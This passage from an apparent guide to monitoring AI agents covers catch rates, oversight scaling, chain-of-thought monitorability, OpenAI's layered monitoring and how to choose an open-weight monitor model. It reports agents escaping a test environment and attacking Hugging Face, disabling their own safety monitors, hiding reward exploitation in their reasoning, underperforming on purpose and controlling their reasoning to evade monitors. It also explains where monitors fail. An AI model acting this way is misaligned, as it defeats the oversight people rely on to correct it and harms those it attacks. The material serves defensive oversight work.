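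The bell-curve model gives a rough idea of what these averages would mean for the example company.

| Agent and what the monitor saw | Catch rate at 5% false alarms (METR) | Estimated catch rate at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning hidden | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-5, raw reasoning visible | 80% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning hidden | 72% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, summary visible | 78% | 54% |

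If the company's 10 bad runs were as hard to spot as GPT-5's side tasks, the monitor would catch two or three of them without the raw reasoning and five or six with it. The rows for GPT-5 and Claude are not comparable with each other because METR kept only runs in which the side task succeeded and the monitor could process the transcript, and these runs differed between the two agents. At OpenAI's request, METR also used only OpenAI models as monitors for the GPT-5 transcripts it generated with visible reasoning.

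METR calls the work early-stage and lists several weaknesses. Fifteen tasks are too few to show which kinds of task are hard to monitor, and METR found no convincing link between task length and difficulty of monitoring. It had not trained the agents or tuned their prompts for concealment, and only a small minority used interesting strategies, so an agent optimized for concealment might evade monitors more often. Better prompts might also improve the monitors. Some transcripts were too long for the older monitors to read, and METR scored these as zero. This affected 23% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's runs, mostly those where the transcript included reasoning. The effect of the horizon ratio is therefore harder to judge when reasoning is visible.

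The thresholds are uncertain too. METR had about 120 innocent runs to set each one, so about six runs determined the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. In the worst cases, the confidence interval for the uncaught share was about 50 percentage points wide. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a single run would have determined the threshold. The company would need about 600 innocent runs to set a 1% threshold as reliably as METR set its 5% thresholds, but it produces far more than that every month.

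### When a single ratio is enough

A horizon ratio is useful only if the same ratio gives about the same protection for weak and strong agents. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to examine this. They had pairs of models play games in which one tried to get past oversight and the other tried to stop it, and gave each model an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

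P(monitor wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_agent − E_monitor) / 400))

If the monitor and the agent have equal ratings, the monitor has a 50% chance. Its chance falls to 24% if the agent is rated 200 points higher, and to 9% at 400 points.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between models' answers. They proposed that skill at a game stays flat until a model has the minimum ability to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. The slope of the rising part is the number of points of game skill a model gains per point of general ability.

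If the slope is the same for agents and monitors, the chance of winning depends only on the gap in general ability. If general ability also rises with the logarithm of the time horizon, a fixed gap corresponds to a fixed horizon ratio, so a single value of R (the largest ratio at which a monitor is still good enough) works for every agent. If the slopes differ, R changes as the models improve.

In a debate game, where the monitor judged between two persuasive models, and in a war game about a model trying to escape, the monitor's skill rose with its general ability, while its opponent's skill barely changed with the opponent's ability. The monitor's own ability therefore mattered more than the gap in ability between the two. In the game Mafia, both sides improved with general ability, but the models looking for the hidden opponent improved faster.

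In the game closest to agent monitoring, one model inserted a hidden flaw into a short program and another inspected the code. The attacker's skill rose faster than the monitor's, so a monitor that keeps the same ratio to its agent would gradually become less effective as both models improve. Stronger attackers' flaws were no harder to spot, but they worked more often. This may partly explain why the uncaught share in METR's study rises with agent strength.

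Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability. The rate was 9.4% in the war game, 10.0% for code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. These estimates allow for a chain of intermediate models, each becoming the trusted overseer of the next, and use the number of links that worked best. A single monitor facing the whole gap would therefore do no better in their model. A longer chain also has more links that can fail. If three links each hold 90% of the time, all three hold only 73% of the time.

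These percentages are win rates in simplified games with models that Engels and colleagues had told to deceive. The example company cannot use them to predict how many bad runs it will find, because they are not catch rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. But they suggest that a developer should retest its monitor after upgrading the agent, even if it upgrades the monitor in proportion.

### Ability and instructions

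In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine models as monitors, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and found no sign that the more capable ones did better. This seems to contradict METR's result.

The monitors had to decide whether an AI service had leaked one customer's data to another. A user asked for a personal detail, the assistant stated a value, and the monitor approved or blocked the session. Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of innocent sessions that the monitor approved. Random guessing scores 50%, and so does blocking everything. For any monitor that reads a single transcript,

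balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the transcripts of leaks differ from those of clean sessions. At a TV of 0 the two kinds of transcript look exactly alike, and no monitor can beat chance, however capable it is. At a TV of 1 they never overlap and a perfect score is possible.

Xu built test sets with known values of TV. When TV was 0, the leaked value was as plausible as the user's own, and all nine models had a balanced accuracy of around 50%, as they should. When TV was 1, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in answer to a question about a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked the type scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. At 60.9%, the catch rate is only 22 points higher than the false-alarm rate.

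Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. Across the seven models tested on both versions, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap. Xu does not explain the remaining 16 points, and a lack of ability could account for some of them.

In another experiment, Xu returned to leaks that don't show in a single transcript and varied what the monitor compared. For the "second run", Xu changed the other customer's data and repeated the same request, so a different answer would reveal a leak.

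| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (told to imagine a second run) |
| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct value on file | 68.2% | 100.0% |

Neither the extra information nor the rule was enough alone. The models also had the option to answer that a case was impossible to verify, but they used it only 12.6% of the time.

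METR's and Xu's results are compatible because they measured different things. METR's monitors received the agent's assignment and a list of suspicious behaviours, so their remaining errors depended more on whether they could follow a long run and judge it sensibly than on whether they knew what to look for. Xu's basic prompt named the monitor's role and asked whether the session was safe to release, but it didn't explain what a leak would look like, and the check was easy once a monitor knew what to check.

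The scoring also differed. METR set a separate threshold for each pairing, which corrects for monitors that are generally too lenient or too strict. Xu scored a plain verdict, and several of the more capable models gave almost the same verdict every time. On the leaks that were impossible to detect from one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean sessions, while Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of leaks. A graded score might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Xu also tested nine models, too few to detect anything but a strong relationship with capability, whereas METR compared models as far apart as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.

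A developer with a weak monitor should therefore improve the monitor's instructions, which takes little time or money, before looking for a stronger model. If the agent fixes bugs, the developer could give the monitor the bug report and lists of the files the agent may change and the services it may contact, and tell it to report anything outside them. GPT-4o noticed the security tool but excused it, which is the kind of mistake an explicit rule might prevent.

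A monitor given precise instructions may miss what they leave out. When Xu told monitors to compare only the requested value, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. When told to block on any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also blocked 75.7% of clean sessions. At that rate, the example company would flag over 7,500 clean runs a month.

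A rule that works for one problem may also fail on another. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A second run with a comparison rule raised the average to 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on data leaks, scored at chance on sycophancy. The leaks were accidental faults, so the study does not show how much good instructions would help against an agent that tries to hide its misbehavior.

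Two frontier models had approved all 40 items in an earlier version of Xu's test as sound, but a simple statistical check found that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Fixing this overturned three of Xu's findings. A team that plants bad runs should likewise look for accidental clues, such as bad runs that are always longer than innocent ones, and not rely on a model's opinion that the test is fair.

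### What visible reasoning adds

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour from the part of the agent's thinking it can see. Monitorability depends on both models, because the agent's reasoning must contain the relevant information and the monitor must be able to understand it. The paper's example is an agent that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that knows basic arithmetic can still follow it. By the same logic, the less capable a monitor is relative to its agent, the more of the reasoning the agent has to spell out.

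OpenAI released most of its monitorability tests and the code for its main measure, so smaller developers can use them. Guan and colleagues also corrected a mistake that a small team could easily repeat. During one training run, the model largely stopped underperforming on purpose, but OpenAI was counting its ordinary wrong answers as cases that the monitor had missed. This made monitors seem to be getting worse at spotting deliberate underperformance. OpenAI now uses some samples to check that the behaviour is real and others to score the monitor.

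Reasoning may be becoming less useful to a monitor in the newest models. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when they knew that someone was monitoring it. By September this was no longer true of its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. In a test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models had to follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could also do more without writing any reasoning. Its time horizon for mathematics problems solved this way was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

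A model that can control its reasoning will not necessarily use this ability to mislead a monitor. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, although Astra sometimes wrote less incriminating reasoning merely because it knew about the monitor. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites similar concerns from Anthropic about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible.

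Monitors need to see a model's actions more as its reasoning becomes less reliable. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage during coding work, monitors that could see its actions did much better than those that saw only its reasoning. One monitor that read the full transcript missed almost nothing. But OpenAI had designed it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms, so the example company can't use this result to predict performance at 1%.

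Actions help a monitor less when the harm consists of doing a job badly. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a software benchmark and avoid detection. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, run on the full transcripts, caught 2.1% of the cases.

A good score on tests like these is limited evidence of protection. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that a monitor's accuracy is not enough to tell whether it will prevent harm, because the greatest risks may come from someone trying to evade it.

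### What each kind of developer needs

Developers who train their own models have the easiest task. An agent with a two-hour horizon has only four times the horizon of a monitor at the cautious trust limit of half an hour, and the monitor can read all of the agent's reasoning. These developers also decide how the agent learns to reason. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the reasoning can teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour, and OpenAI tries to avoid strong pressure of this kind.

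Training can also make a model's reasoning more useful to a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training for a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model. After this training, two other models, GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, could more easily predict from the model's reasoning whether its answer would be safe. The improvement appeared on all three benchmarks of harmful requests. This shows that small monitors can benefit, but the tests covered only single answers, not long agent runs.

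Developers who fine-tune an open-weight model can see its full reasoning too, but they need to check that their training has not made it less informative. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, provide a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. A developer could use the prompt on the same tasks before and after fine-tuning. Emmons and colleagues present it as an addition to tests with deliberately evasive models, which it cannot replace. The developer should also score its monitor with and without access to the reasoning. If the difference is small, leaving the reasoning out will make each transcript shorter and cheaper to monitor.

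Customers who rent a frontier agent have the hardest task. An agent with a 16-hour horizon has 32 times the horizon of a monitor at the half-hour trust limit, and 8 times that of a monitor at a two-hour limit. The monitor also sees at most a summary of the agent's reasoning. METR's 6-point gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that giving the monitor a summary helps, but the result comes from one agent and a small set of tasks. Renters should therefore plan on the catch rate they measure from messages and tool calls alone.

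Developers who rent a model are unlikely to get more access to its raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman recommend that laboratories share it with qualified outsiders, such as independent evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, but they don't include ordinary customers. Laboratories have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train models on it and it may contain dangerous information. Renters can consult the results that OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish for monitors that see only actions. Anthropic also compares monitors with and without access to reasoning on one of its tests. The companies' methods differ too much for these results to be used to rank their agents.

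A renter can make up some of the difference by giving the monitor better instructions and something to compare the run against. It could repeat the 100 runs that the monitor flags each month and have the monitor compare the two versions under a specific rule. The repeats would add about 1% to the cost of running the agents. Xu's results support this method for faults that show up as a difference between runs. Repeating flagged runs will not help with bad runs that the monitor never flagged.

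A company that rents one agent and fine-tunes another can use the same monitor for both, but it should set a separate threshold for each agent. METR did so for every pairing. With a common threshold, innocent runs from the agent whose ordinary work gets higher suspicion scores could fill most of the employee's queue.

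## How frontier laboratories monitor their own agents, and what others can copy

Frontier laboratories use AI agents for much of their own coding and research, and they have to monitor those agents too. OpenAI has described each layer of its monitoring system, and smaller developers can copy much of the design. But OpenAI relies mainly on strong monitors, so we can infer little from its results about how well the same design would work with a deliberately weak one.

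### A monitor as strong as the agent

In March 2026, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among the company's most powerful models. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a LessWrong post by an OpenAI employee who worked on the system, the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported that the monitor reviewed sessions after they had ended. The more severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes. OpenAI found faults such as agents trying to upload files to the public internet, but no real cases of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging.

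Readers of the post asked why a scheming model would report its own misconduct. The employee agreed that collusion between monitor and agent was a concern, but thought the strongest models were still the best main monitors for now. One reason was that most of the misalignment OpenAI saw was an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. Several other monitors, including older models, also read every transcript. The employee did not report the older models' results separately, though these would have been the most useful figures for a developer with only a weak monitor.

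When a model monitors agents built on that same model, the horizon ratio is 1. Good results at that ratio are no evidence of how well a monitor would perform at a ratio of 32, which someone renting a frontier agent may face.

Another reader doubted how OpenAI had checked the monitor. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, but employees may notice only clumsy misbehaviour. The OpenAI employee replied that an agent would first have to think of a better attack, and that the monitor would probably see it planning one because OpenAI's models had so little control over their written reasoning. That reply is less reassuring for GPT-6 Astra, which controls its written reasoning far better.

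### Four layers

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a description of an expanded monitoring system with four layers. The early layers use little computing power to screen a large amount of activity, and the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases.

The first layer consists of probes that read the agent's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as many risks as possible, which causes more false alarms, according to NDTV Profit. A random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag also goes on to the next layer. This sample is better for revealing a weakness in the probes than for catching any one missed run. A single missed run has a 1 in 20 chance of a second look, but if the probes missed 100 similar runs, the sample would include at least one of them 99% of the time.

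Probes are popular as a first layer because they reuse calculations the agent has already made. Anthropic found in 2025 that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use probes as a first stage, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026). That evidence concerns jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into giving forbidden help, and an agent that misbehaves on its own may leave different signs.

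In the second layer, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use to look for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. OpenAI skips the probes for its internal coding agents and its main reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, and sends their activity straight to this reviewer. The reviewer checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

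If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over. It can read all available transcripts of the run, find out what an evaluation was meant to test, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI has separate investigators for security incidents that may need someone to intervene and for behaviour that mainly interests alignment researchers.

The last layer, which OpenAI reserves for sensitive work, compares the transcripts with other evidence, such as network logs, system records and information about past incidents. A security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. Where OpenAI has switched on paging, urgent alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

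OpenAI also leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers its misalignment monitor, and keeps the sample in training, so that the model gains nothing by hiding its misconduct. The company had seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their rewards while concealing this in their reasoning. Any developer that trains its own agents can adopt the same rule at no cost.

### The Hugging Face replay and the September case

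In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) does not independently check the result, because METR left OpenAI's planned remedies out of scope. The attack was also conspicuous, since many agents coordinated it over several days on a shared message board. A single agent that quietly weakens a piece of code would leave much less evidence. Replaying one known attack also cannot show how many false alarms the same settings would produce in a normal week.

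A case from September is better evidence because the system was monitoring a live training run. A model used a network configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment. This account, too, comes from OpenAI, and a single detection doesn't show how often the system catches such breaches.

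### What outsiders can judge

GovAI's researchers wrote in 2026 that they knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published information about monitors that review internal agents' actions after the fact. They concluded that outsiders could not assess how well either company's monitoring worked.

Anthropic tests its monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that someone has constructed to contain harmful actions. It reports how often the monitors flag them. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it, and Anthropic does not report how many attacks get through to a person. GovAI considered OpenAI's comparison with employee reports uninformative if employees catch only obvious cases. It recommended that companies

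- report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment,
- report what fraction of synthetic attacks the system sends to human review,
- report what fraction of those attacks the reviewers then escalate,
- report how long it takes to detect an attack, and
- make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand in for.

The fractions multiply, so one good figure can hide a poor overall result. Suppose a company monitors 99.9% of its traffic, its monitor flags 90% of attacks, later filters keep 70% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they see. With these invented figures, the company would act on only about half of the attacks. OpenAI has published its coverage of internal coding and the detection times for two incidents, but these figures don't show how many attacks are lost between the monitor and the reviewer.

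Google DeepMind has also described its own monitoring, in *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026). Its prototype reads coding agents' transcripts after the fact and sends its findings to people. The company had run it on a million coding tasks. Most of the flagged events came from agents misunderstanding an instruction or being too eager to reach the user's goal, not from hostile intent. The research also helped Google DeepMind build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent.

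Shah and Flynn describe the monitors as "trusted" AI systems, so Google DeepMind's plan sounds closer to trusted monitoring than OpenAI's practice does. In their announcement, they do not explain what makes these systems trusted or how capable they are. They name three measures of success (the fraction of traffic monitored, the fraction of misaligned behaviour caught and the time to respond) but give no results.

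For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received non-public details from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. The companies could withdraw silently or redact information, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them, so a small developer can't use the report to decide whose monitoring to copy.

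### Copying the system, layer by layer

What a smaller developer can copy depends on whether it runs the agent itself or rents it.

| Part of the system | What it needs | Agent on the developer's own machines | Rented agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | The agent's internal activity and examples of bad behaviour | Possible | Not possible |
| Reviewer | A good monitor and the transcript | Possible, with full reasoning | Possible, with a summary of the reasoning at most |
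| Investigator | A capable agent, stored transcripts and an isolated place to run code | Possible, but probably not with a trusted model | The same |
| Comparison with logs | Records that the agent cannot change | Possible | Possible where the agent's tools run on the customer's machines |
| Human response | Someone on call and a way to pause the agent | Mostly in working hours | The same |

Renters lose less than it may seem by having no probes. OpenAI monitors its own coding agents without them, and a probe placed before the monitor can only reduce what the monitor reads. Suppose the example company had a probe that flagged 10% of innocent runs. If the monitor read those and a 5% sample of the rest, it would read about 1,450 of the 10,000 monthly transcripts, or 290 million tokens instead of 2 billion. But a bad run that the probe missed would have only a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the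 monitor. A renter avoids that risk if it can afford to have the monitor read every transcript.

Developers who run their own agents may still want probes to save money or get a second opinion, but they usually have too few bad runs to train them on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this problem on spam and honesty detection in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*. When they had very few examples of what the probe should detect, adding many ordinary examples generally worked better than using equal numbers of each. This suits the example company, which has thousands of innocent runs every month. In its *Research and releases*, OpenAI also has a post on how it trains such classifiers.

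The reviewer is the most important layer to copy, though its value depends on how strong the monitor is. A small developer can still copy OpenAI's practice of checking recent activity at intervals. If the example company's monitor checked each run every 10 steps and read only the latest 10 steps, it would still process 200,000 tokens per run. Rereading the transcript from the beginning each time would raise the total to 1.1 million. Short extracts also suit older models that cannot take in a whole transcript. But the monitor could miss harm spread over many steps, so the company should have it read the whole transcript of any run that gets a middling score.

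A developer can also take its list of suspicious behaviours from a laboratory. Google DeepMind's taxonomy of rogue agent behaviour covers loss of control, sabotage of work and direct harm, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). A developer could base a monitor's instructions on these categories and add specific rules for the task.

The investigator is harder to copy with a trusted model. It has to plan an inquiry, write code and piece together a long sequence of events, and a model that does this well probably exceeds a half-hour trust limit. The example company could rent a stronger model to gather evidence on the 100 runs it flags each month, without letting that model remove any of them from the employee's queue. A dishonest investigator could still mislead the employee about a run.

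Comparing transcripts with logs is probably the most practical check for a developer with a weak monitor, because much of it needs no AI model. An ordinary program can list every outside address an agent contacted and compare it with the addresses the task allows. This check might have caught the breach in September, when a supposedly isolated model reached the internet. Logs are little help when an agent does damage inside files it has permission to edit. OpenAI's agents have disabled or weakened their own monitoring during coding work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), so the developer should also keep the logs and the monitor where the agent cannot alter them.

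*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a composite frontier laboratory where people review tens of transcripts a week, roughly comparable to the 23 or so reviewed by the example company's one employee. The laboratory has far more activity to cover, so it relies much more on the automated layers to choose the right transcripts.

However, the company cannot match the laboratory's response time. An employee who works 40 hours a week is present about 24% of the time, so if the agents run around the clock, roughly three out of four alerts will arrive when nobody is there. The company could compensate by automatically pausing every flagged run until the employee has read it. This would delay only about 1% of its runs, although some would wait over a weekend. Pausing works only if the monitor checks runs while they are still in progress.

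Some developers who rent a model can get help with monitoring from the laboratory that provides it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for selected outside deployments of its most capable models. Where the feature is available, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what caused the alert, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI does not routinely pass these cases to its own reviewers, so the customer still has to provide someone to respond.

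## Where a smaller developer can get a monitoring model

A developer outside the frontier can download an open-weight model, rent a closed one through an API, or reuse an older or smaller model of its own. The best open-weight models are strong enough to monitor most agents, but that strength means a developer can't trust them on the basis that they are too weak to be dangerous. A developer who wants a trusted monitor will therefore usually have to use an older release.

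### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, in the first part of 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at three months and about 7 points.

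Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That was about 2 points below Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier and scored 153.5, and about 8 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later and scored 159.4. Epoch AI gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6, so the gap for any single model is quite uncertain.

The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cyber skills of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the four-month figure on 70 narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2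 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5.

AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or cannot keep a long task going. A monitor has to recognise an attack, which takes less persistence than carrying one out, so the shorter lag may be the better guide for monitoring. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

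Public benchmarks probably make the lag look shorter than it is. Their questions circulate online and can end up in training data, and developers can train a model on the kinds of question a well-known test contains. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. That result is hard to reconcile with a lag of half a year unless the test overstates the model's ability. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks but fell far behind them in an independent British cyber test.

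In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, rebuilt its index so that 60% of the score depends on private questions or withheld answers. The lead of closed over open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. The company replaced several tests at the same time, so secrecy may explain only part of the change. Some of the gap on private tests may also arise because evaluators often avoid the maker's own service to keep their questions secret. Other hosts sometimes get slightly worse results from the same weights.

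Open-weight models would be strong enough to be monitors even if they lagged the frontier by eight months. If the frontier's time horizon doubled every four months, it would be 4 times that of a model eight months behind, which is half the ratio of 8 assumed for the example company. But the open-weight model's time horizon would be far above a trust limit of half an hour or two hours.

### Open-weight models weak enough to trust

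A developer who relies on the inability argument needs a model that resembles the frontier of a few years ago. The half-hour trust limit comes from how Balesni and colleagues judged the best agents in November 2024. Among the closed models of that time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 133.6 and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 134.6 in the October 2025 edition of Epoch AI's index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon METR puts at about an hour, scored between 136.2 and 139.1, depending on how long it could reason.

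Several open-weight models fall in the same range. The memory figures in the table are for the weights alone, compressed to 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter.

| Open-weight model | Release | Index score | Licence, as Epoch AI classes it | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 132.3 | restricted use | about 340 GB |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.5 | restricted use | about 200 GB |
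| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 134.8 | restricted use | about 500 GB |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 135.5 | unrestricted | about 120 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | May 2025 | 139.6 | unrestricted | about 340 GB |

The first four are close to the half-hour limit, and DeepSeek-R1 is closer to one hour. These are rough equivalents, because the index measures general ability and two models with the same score can have different time horizons. A developer should treat the listed models as candidates for the planted-transcript tests and avoid any from the same family as its agent.

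Many older open-weight models, from 2024 and 2025, accept only about 128,000 tokens at once, so the example company would have to split each of its 200,000-token transcripts into at least two parts. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, but it is much too capable to count as trusted.

A smaller developer could also use a newer but smaller model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI within a year. If that held for the models of late 2024, such a card could run a model at the half-hour limit by late 2025. Newer small models are often better at long inputs, though they may also be better at recognising tests.

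A small model can still be capable. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 in the 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index, about a point below the much larger Qwen 3.5 Plus and nearly 3 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI recalculates the index, so scores from different editions are not directly comparable, and a developer should compare candidates within one edition.

### Licences and hardware

The leading open-weight models in late 2026 are far stronger than those in the table. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), and Mistral released Large 4 in the same week (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*). Before that, Artificial Analysis ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 highest among models with published weights. A developer might test one of these models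 and use it as a monitor, but it could not trust the model on the grounds that it is weak.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, with two conditions, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with over 100 million monthly users or over $20 million in monthly revenue must show the model's name in their interface. Neither condition would affect the example company if it ran the model only to check its own agents.

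According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Some older models have stricter licences. Epoch AI lists Mistral Large 2, from 2024, as open for non-commercial use only, so a university group could run it as a monitor but a company would need permission. Licences can change between versions of a model, so a developer should keep a copy of the one that came with its download.

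Hardware is a bigger obstacle than licensing for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Only 104 billion are active for any one token, which reduces the computation, but a server normally has to hold all of the weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes and need 18 data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. GLM-5.2 would need five, since it has 744 billion parameters according to City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026). noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, so its requirements should be similar.

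The older candidates are easier to run. Qwen3-235B-A22B fits on two such processors, and a model with about 30 billion parameters takes up roughly 15 gigabytes and fits on one consumer card. Long transcripts need more memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read.

A small model running on a single data-centre processor can usually read fast enough for the example company, whose 2 billion tokens a month come to about 770 a second if the monitor works around the clock. If the company reviews transcripts only after the agent has finished, it does not need a fast answer for each run and can leave the work for quiet hours.

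A developer without suitable hardware can rent an open-weight model from a hosting service. It gives up some control, but it can move to another host if the first raises its prices or closes. Having other hosts also helps when a provider runs out of capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other organisations could offer the same model. The developer should set its monitoring threshold by testing the model on the host it will use, and repeat the test if it moves.

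### What a rented closed model gives, and its terms

Renting a closed model takes the least work. The provider supplies the hardware, and the model can read a long transcript in one pass. It is also likely to be the most competent monitor available. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index in November. That is 19 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro's October score.

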